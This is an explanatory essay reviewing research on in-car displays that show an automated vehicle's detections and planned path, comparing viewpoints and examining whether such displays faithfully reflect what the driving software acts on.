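A path that shows a fixed number of seconds ahead becomes less useful as the car goes faster, even though the line on the road gets longer. Three seconds might be enough on a residential street. On a faster road, the driver could no longer stop when a three-second path first touched an obstacle, though they might still steer round it.

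These times assume that the driver is looking at the path when it touches the van. In a conference paper comparing hands-on with hands-off driving at Level 2, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) measured how long drivers took to start steering after the car failed, without warning, to stay in its lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel took 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off took 8.5 seconds. A driver approaching the van has to start braking within 3.2 seconds. Someone who started after 3.7 seconds would hit the van at about 34 km/h, and someone who took 8.5 seconds would have hit it long before then. Drivers might respond sooner to the van, because a van growing larger in the windscreen is a stronger signal than a car drifting out of its lane. Still, the comparison suggests that 1.7 seconds to notice and decide is tight, and that a path display would have to help drivers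 notice much sooner to make a difference.

A longer displayed path gives drivers more warning, but the later parts of the plan are more likely to change. Designers therefore have to balance early warning against shifting paths that prompt needless braking.

### Reading the plan in photographs and videos

Swain and colleagues tested whether people could tell a safe path from an unsafe one. In an online experiment, 394 drivers in Australia looked at photographs of traffic with a path drawn on the road, a display the researchers call a "shared intended pathway". The path showed either a safe manoeuvre or a silent failure that would end in a crash. In some photographs, blue boxes also marked the road users and signs that the car had detected. After studying examples and doing two practice trials, participants decided for each photograph whether a human needed to intervene.

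Participants gave the right answer 87 percent of the time, and the boxes did not significantly affect their accuracy or speed. They trusted the car more when it planned a safe manoeuvre (5.5 out of 7) than when it planned an unsafe one (2.2).

Swain and colleagues say that participants anticipated failures with 87 percent accuracy, but that figure includes the safe photographs. Participants made more mistakes on the unsafe ones, so they must have caught fewer than 87 percent of the failures. Swain and colleagues also report 3,151 answers, almost exactly eight per person. The experiment proper had only six photographs, so the total may include the practice trials.

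Participants took 4.8 seconds on average to answer when the path was unsafe and 6.0 seconds when it was safe. These times include taking in a new scene and moving a cursor to a button, which a driver already watching the road would not have to do. Even so, 4.8 seconds is longer than the car takes to reach the van. The photographs stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so the experiment shows that people can understand a path when they have time to study it, but not that they would notice the path change while only half watching the road.

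The boxes did not help because they were the same in the safe and unsafe versions of a scene. People could detect the failure only from the path. Boxes might have helped if the car had failed to mark the pedestrian it was about to hit.

The paper describes the car as a Level 3 vehicle that needs active supervision, but watching for silent failures is the driver's job at Level 2, where such a display would be useful.

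*Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024) tested the same display in six videos, each showing 10 to 15 seconds of automated driving with no display, with the path, or with the path and boxes. People who saw the path reported less stress, found the display more useful and were more willing to use automated vehicles. Adding boxes further raised ratings of usefulness and willingness. The study also asked about trust and situation awareness, but the abstract reports no benefit for either.

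This experiment adds less evidence than its size suggests. Like the photograph experiment, which was part of a larger online study, it had 394 participants in Australia with a mean age of 28.24 years, so the two papers apparently describe the same people. The participants watched the car and rated it but did not have to decide whether to intervene. Lower stress is pleasant for a passenger, but it helps someone supervising the car only if they keep watching.

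### Six silent failures in a simulator

Wang and colleagues' experiment was much closer to real supervision. The 48 participants, half of them women, were aged 23 to 42, had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year and knew driver assistance systems. They sat in a moving simulator with a full car cabin while the car drove itself through a city, and could take over by steering or braking.

The researchers divided them into four groups of 12:

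- One group had no display.
- One saw detection marks, which were labelled boxes in yellow for traffic lights and signs, blue for pedestrians, and red for vehicles and obstacles.
- One saw the planned path with its shaded stopping area.
- One saw both the detection marks and the path.

Half of each group drove by day and half at night, so each combination had only six people. After a practice drive that included one silent failure, all drivers experienced the same six failures in different orders. In three, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, the hazard was at first hidden by trees and fences at a junction, an advertising board on a bend, or a parked vehicle much like the van. Drivers could see the hazard, or the object hiding it, 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

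The car gave no warning in any of the six, but the displays revealed the failures because the researchers had designed them to. Experimenters had driven the routes beforehand, and the simulator replayed the recordings with the graphics on top. For the failures, the researchers left out the box that should have marked the hazard, drew the path straight through the hazard, or did both. The experiment tested what drivers can do with a display that faithfully shows what the car detects and plans. It did not test whether the path on a production car's screen matches the one the car follows.

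After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the car and how safe they had felt. The table shows the significant differences from the group without a display.

| Display | Self-rated situation awareness (average 5.2 out of 7) | Trust (scores ranged from 0 to 91) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection marks | 0.6 higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
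| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

Detection marks thus raised awareness most, and only the displays with a planned path raised trust, even though the paths led into pedestrians, a parked car and roadworks. An unsafe path lowered trust sharply in the photograph experiment, but those participants compared safe and unsafe paths, whereas this experiment compared drivers who saw a path with drivers who saw none. Drivers may appreciate a car that shows what it is going to do, even when it is going to do the wrong thing, which is one reason to be wary of trust as a measure of a good display.

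Drivers who saw both the planned path and the detection marks rated their awareness significantly lower than those who saw only the detection marks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two together were too much to take in. In theory, though, the combination should make a failure most obvious, because the driver would see the planned path run through a person who has no detection mark.

The boxes also seem to have been more useful here than in the photographs, probably because a missing box now meant something. However, the photograph experiment measured whether people answered correctly, while this result is about how aware drivers felt.

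### Whether drivers took over

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over or how early. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events that the paper counts, or about 85 percent. However, 48 drivers with six events each should have produced 288 events.

The surroundings mattered far more. Darkness cut the odds of a takeover to about one-fifteenth, so a driver with a 95 percent chance of taking over by day would have had about a 56 percent chance at night. Drivers also took over 0.6 seconds later at night. When the hazard was hidden at first, they took over less often and about a second later than when it was in plain view. A display of detections and plans can help little in these cases until the hazard appears.

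In their discussion, Wang and colleagues describe a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers trust the car less in the dark and are more aware. Their tables show lower trust at night but also lower self-rated awareness. Muscle sensors showed that drivers were more likely to tense an arm or leg in preparation at night. This may be a sign of vigilance, but it didn't lead to better takeovers.

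The criterion for a successful takeover was also generous. The simulator paused and skipped the rest of the scene as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than a tenth of its travel. On average, drivers took control 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, a car that decelerates at 6 m/s² has to start braking 1.2 seconds before it would reach the obstacle to stop in time. Many of the takeovers that counted as successes might therefore have come too late to avoid a crash by braking alone.

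### The indirect path through awareness

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped indirectly. They reasoned that a display might improve a driver's situation awareness, and that better awareness might make a takeover more likely. They separately estimated the effect of a display on awareness, $a$, and the effect of awareness on takeovers, $b$, and multiplied them to get the indirect effect, $a \times b$. The direct effect is the display's effect on takeovers apart from awareness.

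| Compared with no display | Effect on awareness ($a$) | Effect of awareness on takeover ($b$) | Indirect effect ($a \times b$) | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection marks | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Planned path | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

All three indirect effects on taking over were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. Only the detection marks had a significant indirect effect on how early the drivers took over.

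The direct and indirect effects of the detection marks add up to 0.44, almost all of it through awareness. For the planned path, the indirect gain of 0.33 and the direct loss of 0.34 cancel out. The direct figure is very uncertain, so the path may not have done any harm. But the experiment gives no reason to think that drivers who saw the path took over more often than drivers who saw nothing.

The evidence that awareness affects takeovers is also weaker than the evidence that displays affect awareness. The researchers assigned the displays at random, so differences in awareness between the groups probably come from the displays or from chance. They couldn't assign awareness, and a driver who takes over more readily may simply be a more attentive person, who would also report being more aware. Drivers also filled in the questionnaire after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone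 who has just braked for a pedestrian is more likely to say that they understood the situation well than someone who has just hit one. Part of the link could therefore come from the takeover influencing the rating. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome may have influenced the ratings.

The researchers also recorded brain activity. Drivers who rated their awareness higher had weaker alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) towards the back of the head, a pattern that earlier research links to visual attention. This suggests that the ratings measured more than hindsight, though the relationship was weak. The researchers also tested models of a similar chain from displays through awareness to these brain and muscle signals, but the models didn't fit the data.

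The lack of a direct effect does not prove that displays don't help. The researchers calculated that their experiment had a more than 85 percent chance of detecting a large effect of the display, but only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium one. The drivers also faced six failures in one session, after a practice failure. That keeps drivers far more alert than a month of uneventful commuting would, which leaves less for a display to improve. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jung, Labriola and Baek in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures at Level 2.

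### Which parts people miss

A car could display its detections, forecasts, plans and current actions all at once, but this could clutter the display, so it helps to know which of them people can do without. In *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles*, Meguia, Debernard and colleagues (2019) compared five augmented-reality interfaces in a study with 45 participants. They divided the car's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying them out. The interfaces showed some or all of these functions, and they measured participants' situation awareness, discomfort and preferences.

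The results were inconsistent across measures, and the paper presents them as preliminary. An interface without transparency did not help people understand the surroundings, and participants liked the most transparent interface best. Acquiring information and carrying out actions seemed to be the functions most worth showing. In the van example, this would mean showing that the car has detected the van and is now moving out, and perhaps leaving out the reasoning in between. But with only 45 participants and inconsistent results, the study can't establish that drivers would manage without that reasoning.

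Müller and colleagues did the opposite, removing one kind of information at a time. They recruited 18 employees and interns from Bosch, the car parts maker, and analysed the answers of 17. Participants wore an augmented-reality headset in the passenger seat of a mock-up car and watched two real drives through a junction in Ulm. In one, the car turned right without stopping, and in the other it merged into a gap between two vehicles. Roadside sensors supposedly gave the car the positions of vehicles that buildings hid from its passengers.

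Participants saw four versions of each drive. One showed the car's own actions (its path, speed and chosen gap), the other vehicles, and the area that the roadside sensors covered. Each of the other versions left out one of these three. After every version, participants rated the car's reliability, how well they understood it and how much they trusted it.

Leaving out the sensor coverage made no significant difference. Leaving out either the car's own actions or the other vehicles lowered nearly all the ratings. For the merge, average understanding fell from 4.3 out of 5 with everything shown to below 3 when either was left out. The exception was trust in the car during the right turn, which did not fall significantly when the car's actions were left out.

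This design measures how much people miss something after researchers have explained it and they have seen it in other versions, which probably exaggerates its importance. There was no version without graphics, the participants worked for a company with an interest in the technology, and they had nothing to supervise. Still, the finding about planned actions agrees with *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, which reports that, in a 216-person comparison in Ulm, showing the car's own path increased trust.

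Displaying only the planned path may not be enough. At the merge, if the display shows a line leading into a road hidden by buildings but not the vehicles that the sensors have detected there, a passenger could reasonably think that the car is about to pull out blind. A driver approaching the stopped van could be similarly confused if the cameras detect a pedestrian whom the driver can't see, because the path might then end well short of the van for no visible reason.

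## Overhead, third-person and windscreen views

A driver who sees the planned path end well short of the van needs to see the pedestrian on the van's far side, but can't from the driver's seat. A view from above would show both. Graphics software can draw the street from any position, so the car doesn't need an overhead camera. Designers can show the same boxes, arrows and planned path on the windscreen, in a third-person view from behind and above the car, or on an overhead map, which many researchers call a bird's-eye view. The viewpoint affects which of the car's mistakes people notice and how long they have to look away from the road to find them.

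### What each viewpoint shows

*The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness and mental workload* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on cameras in these positions. The table draws on that review and on the geometry of the three views.

| Viewpoint | Shows well | Shows badly | Work for the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen overlay | Which object a mark refers to, and whether the car will steer | Distances far ahead, and anything beside or behind the car | Little, if the graphics line up with the road |
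| Third-person view | Traffic on all sides, including the gap behind | Distances, which shrink towards the top of the picture | Matching the picture with the road |
| Overhead map | Distances and gaps | What an object is and how tall it is | Matching the picture with the road from an unfamiliar angle |

An overhead map is better for checking whether the car will brake, and showing its planned path on the windscreen is better for checking whether it will pull out. On the windscreen, five-second paths for holding speed and for stopping behind the van end less than half a degree apart. On a map that is 15 cm tall and covers 100 m of road, they end 3 cm apart, or about 2.6 degrees for someone sitting 70 cm away. Steering is harder to see on the map, where a 2 m move to clear the van takes up only 3 mm, or about a quarter of a degree, compared with almost two degrees on the windscreen.

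Designers can make the map easier to read by showing less road. If it covers only 30 m, the 2 m move grows to 1 cm on the screen. But a cautious driver at 50 km/h needs 37 m to stop, so the van would appear on the map too late.

Drivers also have to match any picture on a screen with the street. People in the first of the 2021 segmentation experiments found this more demanding than looking at marks on the windscreen. A supervising driver is not watching the road while looking at the screen.

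### How software draws the street

In a typical reconstructed scene, the driving computer sends a list of objects and lanes many times a second. An invented list for the street with the van might include:

| Object | Class | Position | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Van | 60 m ahead, 1.5 m to the right | 5.5 × 2.0 m | 0 km/h |
| 18 | Car | 90 m ahead, 3 m to the left | 4.4 × 1.8 m | 45 km/h, oncoming |

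A graphics engine, the kind of software that draws video games, then picks a ready-made 3D model for each class and puts it in the listed position. It draws the lanes, adds a model of the car itself and shows the scene from a virtual camera. Moving the camera changes the view without adding any information to the list.

Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, built a small-scale street from parts like these. They took car models from online suppliers and made the model of the participant's car match the one the participant sat in. They timed the animations by hand to fit films of real driving, so no driving computer was involved.

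The object list records the van's length and width but not its open door or flashing hazard lights. If the software has no class for a rubbish bag or a fallen branch, the list may omit it and the graphics engine may have no model to draw. Unless the designers add more information to the list, an object detected with low confidence looks as sharp in the picture as one detected with high confidence. The ready-made model also adds details, such as wheels and mirrors, that the car may never have detected.

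In the case of the hidden pedestrian, the most important omission is the area that the sensors can't see. An overhead map appears to show what is behind the van, but the engine can draw a pedestrian there only if one is on the list. Otherwise, the space looks the same as pavement that the car has checked and found empty. A real camera on a mast could detect the pedestrian, as could the roadside sensors that Müller and colleagues imagined for their junction.

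### Checking the map in fog

An overhead map can show the reason for a manoeuvre that looks reckless from the driver's seat. In *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (2022), Woide, Colley and colleagues put 28 drivers in a simulator, on a two-lane country road in fog that limited the view to 50 m. The car drove itself at up to 100 km/h and overtook a slower vehicle four times. The drivers had read that the car's radar could detect traffic through the fog. The researchers told them to cancel an overtake by braking whenever they felt uncomfortable or unsafe.

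Nobody could have judged these overtakes by eye, because an oncoming car also travelling at 100 km/h would have met the overtaking car 0.9 seconds after coming into view.

The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of seven. Two groups had an overhead map on the centre screen, showing the course of the road and the other traffic. The other two saw only the current manoeuvre and the traffic rules. In each pair, one group met oncoming vehicles and the other met none. Drivers who had a map and met oncoming vehicles could check its accuracy, because a vehicle on the screen soon came out of the fog. With no oncoming vehicles, the map showed only an empty lane, which would have looked the same if the radar had failed to detect something.

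The group that could check the map rejected 18 percent of the overtakes (about 5 of 28), while the other three groups rejected 68 percent on average. Drivers whose map showed an empty oncoming lane trusted the car less than drivers with no map. Both groups with maps could see that the car had correctly detected the slow vehicle ahead, but this evidently didn't convince them that it could detect oncoming vehicles.

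Woide and colleagues recommend displaying the map all the time, so that drivers can test it before they have to rely on it. This would help only partly in the van example. A driver who has seen many pedestrians on the map and then on the pavement has good evidence that the car detects pedestrians in plain view, but little evidence about whether it detects those behind vans.

The groups were very small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. According to the paper's analysis, having both a map and traffic to check it against could cut the odds of rejection by an additional 14 percent to over 99 percent.

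The study also treats rejections as something to reduce, which makes sense because the simulated car was Level 4 and always avoided a collision. A Level 2 driver, who must supervise the car, is right to refuse to overtake blind in fog. The radar never failed, so the experiment can't show whether drivers who had come to trust the map would have noticed a vehicle missing from it.

Checking the map also took time. Only eight people with maps had usable eye-tracking data, and they looked at the display for about six seconds on average between the announcement of an overtake and the manoeuvre. A car at 100 km/h travels about 170 m in that time, though the drivers may have spread it over several glances. Looking at the display for that long does no harm at Level 4 but would be a serious problem for a driver who has to watch the road.

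### Four layouts in a driverless pod

Passengers can look at a screen for as long as they like. In *The influence of system transparency on trust*, Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave 25 employees of a British carmaker rides in a small driverless pod. It drove slowly around a Coventry warehouse set up to look like a town centre, with cardboard pedestrians. Researchers also played a cyclist the pod had to swerve around and a pedestrian it had to stop for.

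Each participant took four four-minute rides, one with each layout:

- A journey tracker above the windscreen showed the destination, arrival time and progress.
- A third-person animation showed the pod and its surroundings on a 14-inch screen below the windscreen.
- A live camera feed appeared on the same screen, with graphics drawn over it.
- A see-through 42-inch display in place of the windscreen put the graphics over the real scene.

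The last three marked pedestrians and showed the planned path. The detections were staged, because the pod followed a programmed route and the software played prepared graphics when the pod reached set points.

| Measure | Third-person animation | Camera feed | See-through windscreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the ride (12 to 84; 60.4 before any ride) | 64.0 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| Average rank (1 is best; the tracker got 3.2) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
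| Complaints about looking at it too much | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| Complaints about motion sickness | 6 | 13 | None listed |

Trust did not differ significantly between the three viewpoints. Participants trusted only the see-through windscreen significantly more than the journey tracker, and ranked only the animation significantly higher. The evidence therefore doesn't favour one viewpoint overall.

In interviews, people liked that the animation showed all sides of the pod, but complained of having to look up to find out what it had detected. Eight comments, some possibly from the same person, praised the windscreen display for not causing motion sickness. Oliveira and colleagues attribute the sickness to a conflict between the eyes, which are on a screen inside the pod, and the sense of balance, which registers the turns. The pod drove ten laps of a small course in four minutes, so an ordinary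 trip would probably cause less sickness.

Some passengers also questioned whether they needed any of this information. A few said they couldn't act on it, and others expected to lose interest once they trusted the pod. These preferences are a poor guide to what a supervising driver needs, because that driver can act on the information and must keep paying attention to it.

### Graphics that drift off their targets

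The most common complaint about the see-through windscreen was its dark, low-contrast picture, which may be specific to the prototype. Other problems are harder to avoid. In turns, the planned path slid towards the edge of the display and almost disappeared, because the windscreen points straight ahead while the path bends away. An overhead map avoids this problem.

The graphics also lined up with the scene from only one head position. The team gave passengers a foam headrest and asked them not to move much, but still received 13 comments that the marks were slightly off.

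Small head movements matter because the glass is much closer than the road. Suppose the glass is 1 m from the driver's eyes and the van is 60 m away. If the driver's head moves 5 cm sideways, a mark on the glass shifts 59 times as far at the van's distance, or almost 3 m. That is more than the width of the van, so the mark could end up on the pavement or in the oncoming lane. A head-up display whose graphics appear to float 10 m ahead would reduce the shift to 25 cm. The car could also track the driver's head and redraw the mark, but an ordinary display can't do this for two people looking at the same glass.

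Oliveira and colleagues suggest drawing larger boxes to allow for error. This works for a passenger who only wants to know that the car has detected someone, but a supervising driver would find it harder to tell which of two people standing close together a box marks.

People seem to like having graphics attached to the scene if the graphics line up with it. In an online experiment in *Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Peillard and colleagues, 2025), viewers were shown how soon the car would reach an object. They trusted the car more, felt safer and found objects easier to detect when this information was attached to the scene than when it stayed in a fixed place on the screen. In the paper's other experiments, the best way to highlight an object depended on the situation, with boxes and spotlights working better when something was partly hidden or ambiguous. All the experiments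 used recorded videos, in which the graphics line up for every viewer.

Other evidence suggests that having graphics matters more than where they appear. Colley (2021) compared four displays in virtual reality with 20 people. The displays used augmented reality, a head-up display or bands of light. All four raised trust and perceived safety compared with no display, but hardly differed from each other. With so few people, the experiment could have missed real differences.

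The viewers in these experiments judged the displays as passengers. A person's role strongly affects what a display has to do, so Vezzani, Strada and Bottino (2026) organise their review of windscreen displays, *A Review of Automotive AR-HUD Interfaces Across Driver Roles and Vehicle Automation*, by role.

### A chauffeur or a small street

A display could also show a character reacting to the street instead of the street itself. Haeuslschmid and colleagues compared the two in a parked Volkswagen Passat, with films of city driving projected onto the garage wall in front of the car. Thirty people, with an average age of 26, watched three seven-minute films, each with a different head-up display.

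The first display showed the small-scale street with symbols for nearby objects, traffic lights and dangers. The second showed a cartoon chauffeur who responded to the same events by looking at the object or traffic light. The third showed only the car's indicators.

The researchers expected the chauffeur to do best, because people are used to trusting human drivers. On a trust scale from 0 to 4, the street averaged 2.9, the chauffeur 2.7 and the indicators 2.4, but these differences became statistically significant only when people rated all three side by side at the end. Such ratings probably exaggerate differences, since people can see what the researchers are comparing. Even straight after each film, though, people felt significantly safer with the street than with the indicators. Asked which display they would want in their own car, 18 people chose the street, six the chauffeur, four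 the indicators and two none.

Some participants said they felt safer with no display. Others thought the car's cautious driving showed uncertainty, although a human drove it in the films. The study examined passengers' first impressions. The chauffeur would also be much less useful to a supervising driver, because its glance towards a group of pedestrians doesn't show which of them the car has detected.

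### Helping a stopped vehicle from a distance

Remote assistants work from an office and help a Level 4 vehicle when it can't decide what to do. They have no windscreen, so they see every view on a screen. In the experiment by Schrank and colleagues, 37 people played this role for a simulated shuttle bus that had stopped at a busy junction with a broken traffic light link. They watched for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pressed a button, and the bus turned left by itself.

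Every participant used three camera positions: roughly the driver's view, a third-person view from 7 m up and 12 m behind the front of the bus, and an overhead view from 30 m up. Fog limited the view to 25 m in half of the 24 turns, and boxes marked the relevant road users in half.

| Camera | Collisions per turn in fog, no boxes | Collisions per turn in fog, with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's view | 0.36 | 0.12 |
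| Third-person view | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Overhead view | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The paper describes these figures as the share of turns with a collision, but some people scored 1.5, so they look more like collisions per turn.

Camera position had no significant overall effect on collisions, but it mattered in fog. The third-person camera was about 10 m further back than the driver's view, so the fog probably hid more of the oncoming traffic. With boxes, the three views were equally safe. People took longer to decide with boxes, averaging 28 seconds compared with 23 without, perhaps because they were checking more carefully.

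Some of the paper's labels are unreliable. Its list of camera positions labels the camera that points straight down "third-person", and its discussion warns that the overhead view was associated with poorer performance, although the results show that view with the fewest collisions in fog without boxes. If the overhead and third-person labels were also swapped in the results, the overhead view would be the worst in fog.

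The findings apply to remote staff, whose situation differs from a driver's. The overhead camera showed them the simulated street, including anything the bus had failed to detect, whereas a map in a car can show only what is on the car's list of detected objects. The remote staff were also helping a stationary vehicle and could wait for another gap, while a driver approaching the van has about three seconds to brake.

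### What robotaxi passengers see

The screen in a robotaxi is meant to inform and reassure passengers, who have no driving to supervise. In a presentation, Waymo invites riders to use the screen to follow what the car detects and the route it is taking. Waymo (2019) explains the design with the example of a car that has stopped for longer than usual. The rider looks at the screen, which always shows a simplified picture of what the sensors detect, and sees where the pedestrians are and a message such as "yielding to pedestrians".

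Google Design's *Trusting driverless cars* describes how the designers chose what to draw on the car's screen. They show other vehicles as flat blue rectangles because they worried that an earlier version would make riders doubt how well the car understood its surroundings. They draw pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones more realistically to reassure riders that the car has detected them, and highlight pedestrians with white spotlights. The screen also shows nearby buildings to help riders see where they are, but dims them so they don't distract from the traffic.

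These choices are sensible for a passenger. A supervising driver has little use for the buildings, but would need to know when the software is unsure whether something is a pedestrian. A realistic figure can hide that uncertainty.

Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (July 2026) announced a redesigned interface for its new Ojai robotaxi. Riders can also use Google's Gemini assistant to adjust the cabin, get information about the journey and learn about Waymo. Gemini does not drive the car, so it could correctly explain an unexpected stop only if the driving software gave it the reason.

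## Whether the display matches what the vehicle acts on

The pictures, marks and arrows on a car's screen, like Gemini's answers about a stop, depend on what the driving software passes on. A display is faithful if its content matches the information the vehicle acts on. Even an accurate picture of the street can be unfaithful, because the software that draws it may detect a pedestrian that the steering software ignores.

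### Four cases at the van

Suppose the pedestrian has moved to the front corner of the van, where the driver and the cameras can both barely see them. The screen may or may not show the pedestrian, and the car may or may not plan to slow for them.

| On the screen | The car's plan | What the driver would conclude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian shown | Slow for the pedestrian | The car will deal with it | Right |
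| Pedestrian missing | Hold 50 km/h | The car has missed someone | Right, and the driver brakes |
| Pedestrian missing | Slow for the pedestrian | The car has missed someone | Wrong, and the driver brakes needlessly |
| Pedestrian shown | Hold 50 km/h | The car will deal with it | Wrong, and nobody brakes |

When the screen matches the car's plan, the driver correctly judges whether the car will respond to a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian is missing from both. If the screen omits a pedestrian the car has planned for, the driver brakes unnecessarily, which wastes a few seconds and might surprise someone following closely. After several such scares, the driver may stop reacting to pedestrians missing from the screen, including those the car has missed.

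The worst case for a supervising driver is a display that shows the surroundings correctly while the car plans the wrong manoeuvre. The driver sees the pedestrian both on the screen and in the street, and waits for the car to slow. Without a screen, the driver would at least have had to wonder whether the car had detected the pedestrian. A cautious driver had only about 1.7 seconds to notice a problem and decide to brake for the van, and a reassured driver can easily let that time pass. The Ulm viewers' ratings of the car's steering showed that graphics affect what people think of the driving. Drawing the planned path on the same screen may not help, because a path shows speed badly.

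An invented example shows how useful a partly faithful display is. The car fails to plan for the pedestrian in 10 out of 1,000 encounters like this one.

| | Car plans for the pedestrian | Car fails to |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows the pedestrian | 980 | 5 |
| Screen omits the pedestrian | 10 | 5 |

A pedestrian missing from the screen is a strong warning here, because the car has failed in 5 of those 15 encounters. When the pedestrian does appear, the chance of a failure falls only from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, so the driver still needs to watch. If a driver would have caught 8 of the 10 failures without a screen, and with it catches all 5 that it exposes, they must also catch at least 3 of the other 5 to do as well as before. A driver who relaxes whenever the pedestrian appears on the screen would catch fewer than that.

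### One list or two branches

The display is easier to match to what the vehicle acts on when the software has separate stages. If the planner and the graphics engine read the same object list, the planner has received every pedestrian shown on the screen. Engineers can record the list and the plan and compare them.

Even then, the display software may filter out some objects, smooth away flicker or draw everything slightly late. The planner can also receive an object and give it too little weight. The picture shows what information the planner had, but the driver still has to look at the path or the car's motion to see how the planner used it.

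An end-to-end model may have no such list. Tesla's release note for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), says that a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. *四大工程秘密* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reports that Tesla has since gradually removed the hand-specified intermediate outputs. More recent research systems do without object labels even in training. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) describes a camera-only planner whose perception part learns from raw images by combining several existing vision models, with no labels made for driving. The planner learns its paths from a second model trained in simulation. This process does not require the network to output an entry such as "pedestrian, 60 m ahead".

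To put a pedestrian on the screen, engineers then have to add something to the network. The arrangement is easiest to follow in symbols. An encoder $E$ turns the camera images $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, known as features. A driving branch $D$ turns the features into an action $a$, and a display branch $G$ turns the same features into a picture $y$:

$$z = E(x), \qquad a = D(z), \qquad y = G(z)$$

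Suppose one of the numbers in $z$, called $h$, is 1 when a pedestrian is at the corner of the van and 0 otherwise. The display branch draws a figure when $h$ is 1. The driving branch sets the car's speed in km/h by a simple rule with a weight $w$ that it learned in training:

$$v = 50 - w h$$

If the weight $w$ is 20, the car slows to 30 km/h for the pedestrian. If $w$ is 0, it continues at 50 km/h. The display shows the same picture in both cases because it doesn't use $w$. Real networks have billions of weights and no single number for a pedestrian, but with them, too, the picture can stay the same when the car's action changes.

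A driving branch might neglect useful information for known reasons. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents an openly published training method, names the copycat problem and target point bias as two key challenges. In the copycat problem, a network trained on recordings of human drivers learns to continue the car's recent motion, which imitates them well because people mostly go on doing what they were doing a moment ago. Such a network can hold 50 km/h past the van because it was already doing 50 km/h. Target point bias arises when the network receives a point further along the route and learns to head for it instead of responding to the road in front. In either case, the features might still contain everything a display needs to draw the pedestrian.

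Whether a display matches what the vehicle acts on also depends on where in the system the display gets its data. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that compresses the features from several cameras into a small set of summaries before it plans. A display that used the features from before this compression could show objects that the planner never receives. A display that used the summaries could show only what the planner receives, though the planner might still ignore part of it.

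### Reading out an end-to-end model

Engineers can get readable outputs from a driving network in several ways, and these outputs differ in how closely they are tied to the driving. Auxiliary outputs come from side tasks, such as detecting objects, which some networks learn along with driving. Learning to detect pedestrians pushes the encoder to keep information about them, but it doesn't force the driving branch to use that information.

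Some extra outputs are part of the decision. Kirby and colleagues' model proposes many candidate paths, predicts separate scores for each on aspects such as safety, comfort and efficiency, and uses these scores to choose the final path. A display could therefore accurately explain the choice by showing that squeezing past the van scored worse on safety than stopping behind it. The score might be wrong, since the model learns to imitate a reference scorer, but the display would still show the score the car used. However, a low safety score does not identify the pedestrian.

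After training, engineers can also teach a second model to decode the features into boxes, a map or a whole picture. This can't make the driving worse, because the driving branch doesn't change. However, a powerful decoder can extract faint information that the driving branch doesn't use, and fill the gaps with whatever its own training made likely, so a better picture isn't evidence that the display more closely matches what the vehicle acts on.

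The planned path is usually the safest thing to show because the car's controls follow it. But some networks output steering and braking commands directly, so they have no path to display. Their makers have to calculate a path from the commands or train another output to predict it, and then check that it matches what the car does.

### Changing one thing and watching the car

A direct test of a display's faithfulness is to change a displayed item and see whether the driving changes. When the display and the planner share an object list, an engineer can replay a recording, delete a pedestrian from the list and run the planner again. If the planned speed rises from 30 to 50 km/h, the planner was using that entry.

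For an end-to-end model, the engineer can instead edit the camera recording to remove the pedestrian and keep the van. If the pedestrian disappears from the display but the planned speed stays the same, the display depends on something that does not affect the driving. A more precise test changes the model's features rather than the images, searching for the smallest change that removes the pedestrian from the display.

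Both versions can give misleading results. The car may slow for the van anyway, in which case removing the pedestrian would not change even a good planner's output. The test therefore needs scenes where whether the car slows should depend on the pedestrian. Editing the image may also leave a smudge that the network reacts to, so engineers should make an equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as a shop window, and check that the car's plan stays the same. A large change to the features may put the network in a state that never occurs on the road.

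The number of test scenes also matters. If the car responds correctly in all 300 scenes of a test, its true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, because at that rate 300 scenes would contain no failures about one time in twenty. For a driver supervising the car, the most relevant scenes are those where the car's plan was wrong. A carmaker could collect the moments when drivers took over for a hazard and count how often the screen was showing that hazard correctly. The higher the share, the more often the display made a failure look safe.

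### Tesla's Reality View

Tesla's newest display, Reality View, replaces the simplified 3D models on the centre screen with a lifelike moving picture of the street, seen from a virtual camera above the car. It is part of version 15 of Full Self-Driving, which is still a supervised system. Tesla began sending version 15 to its first customers on 21 November 2026 and plans a wider release in December, according to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026).

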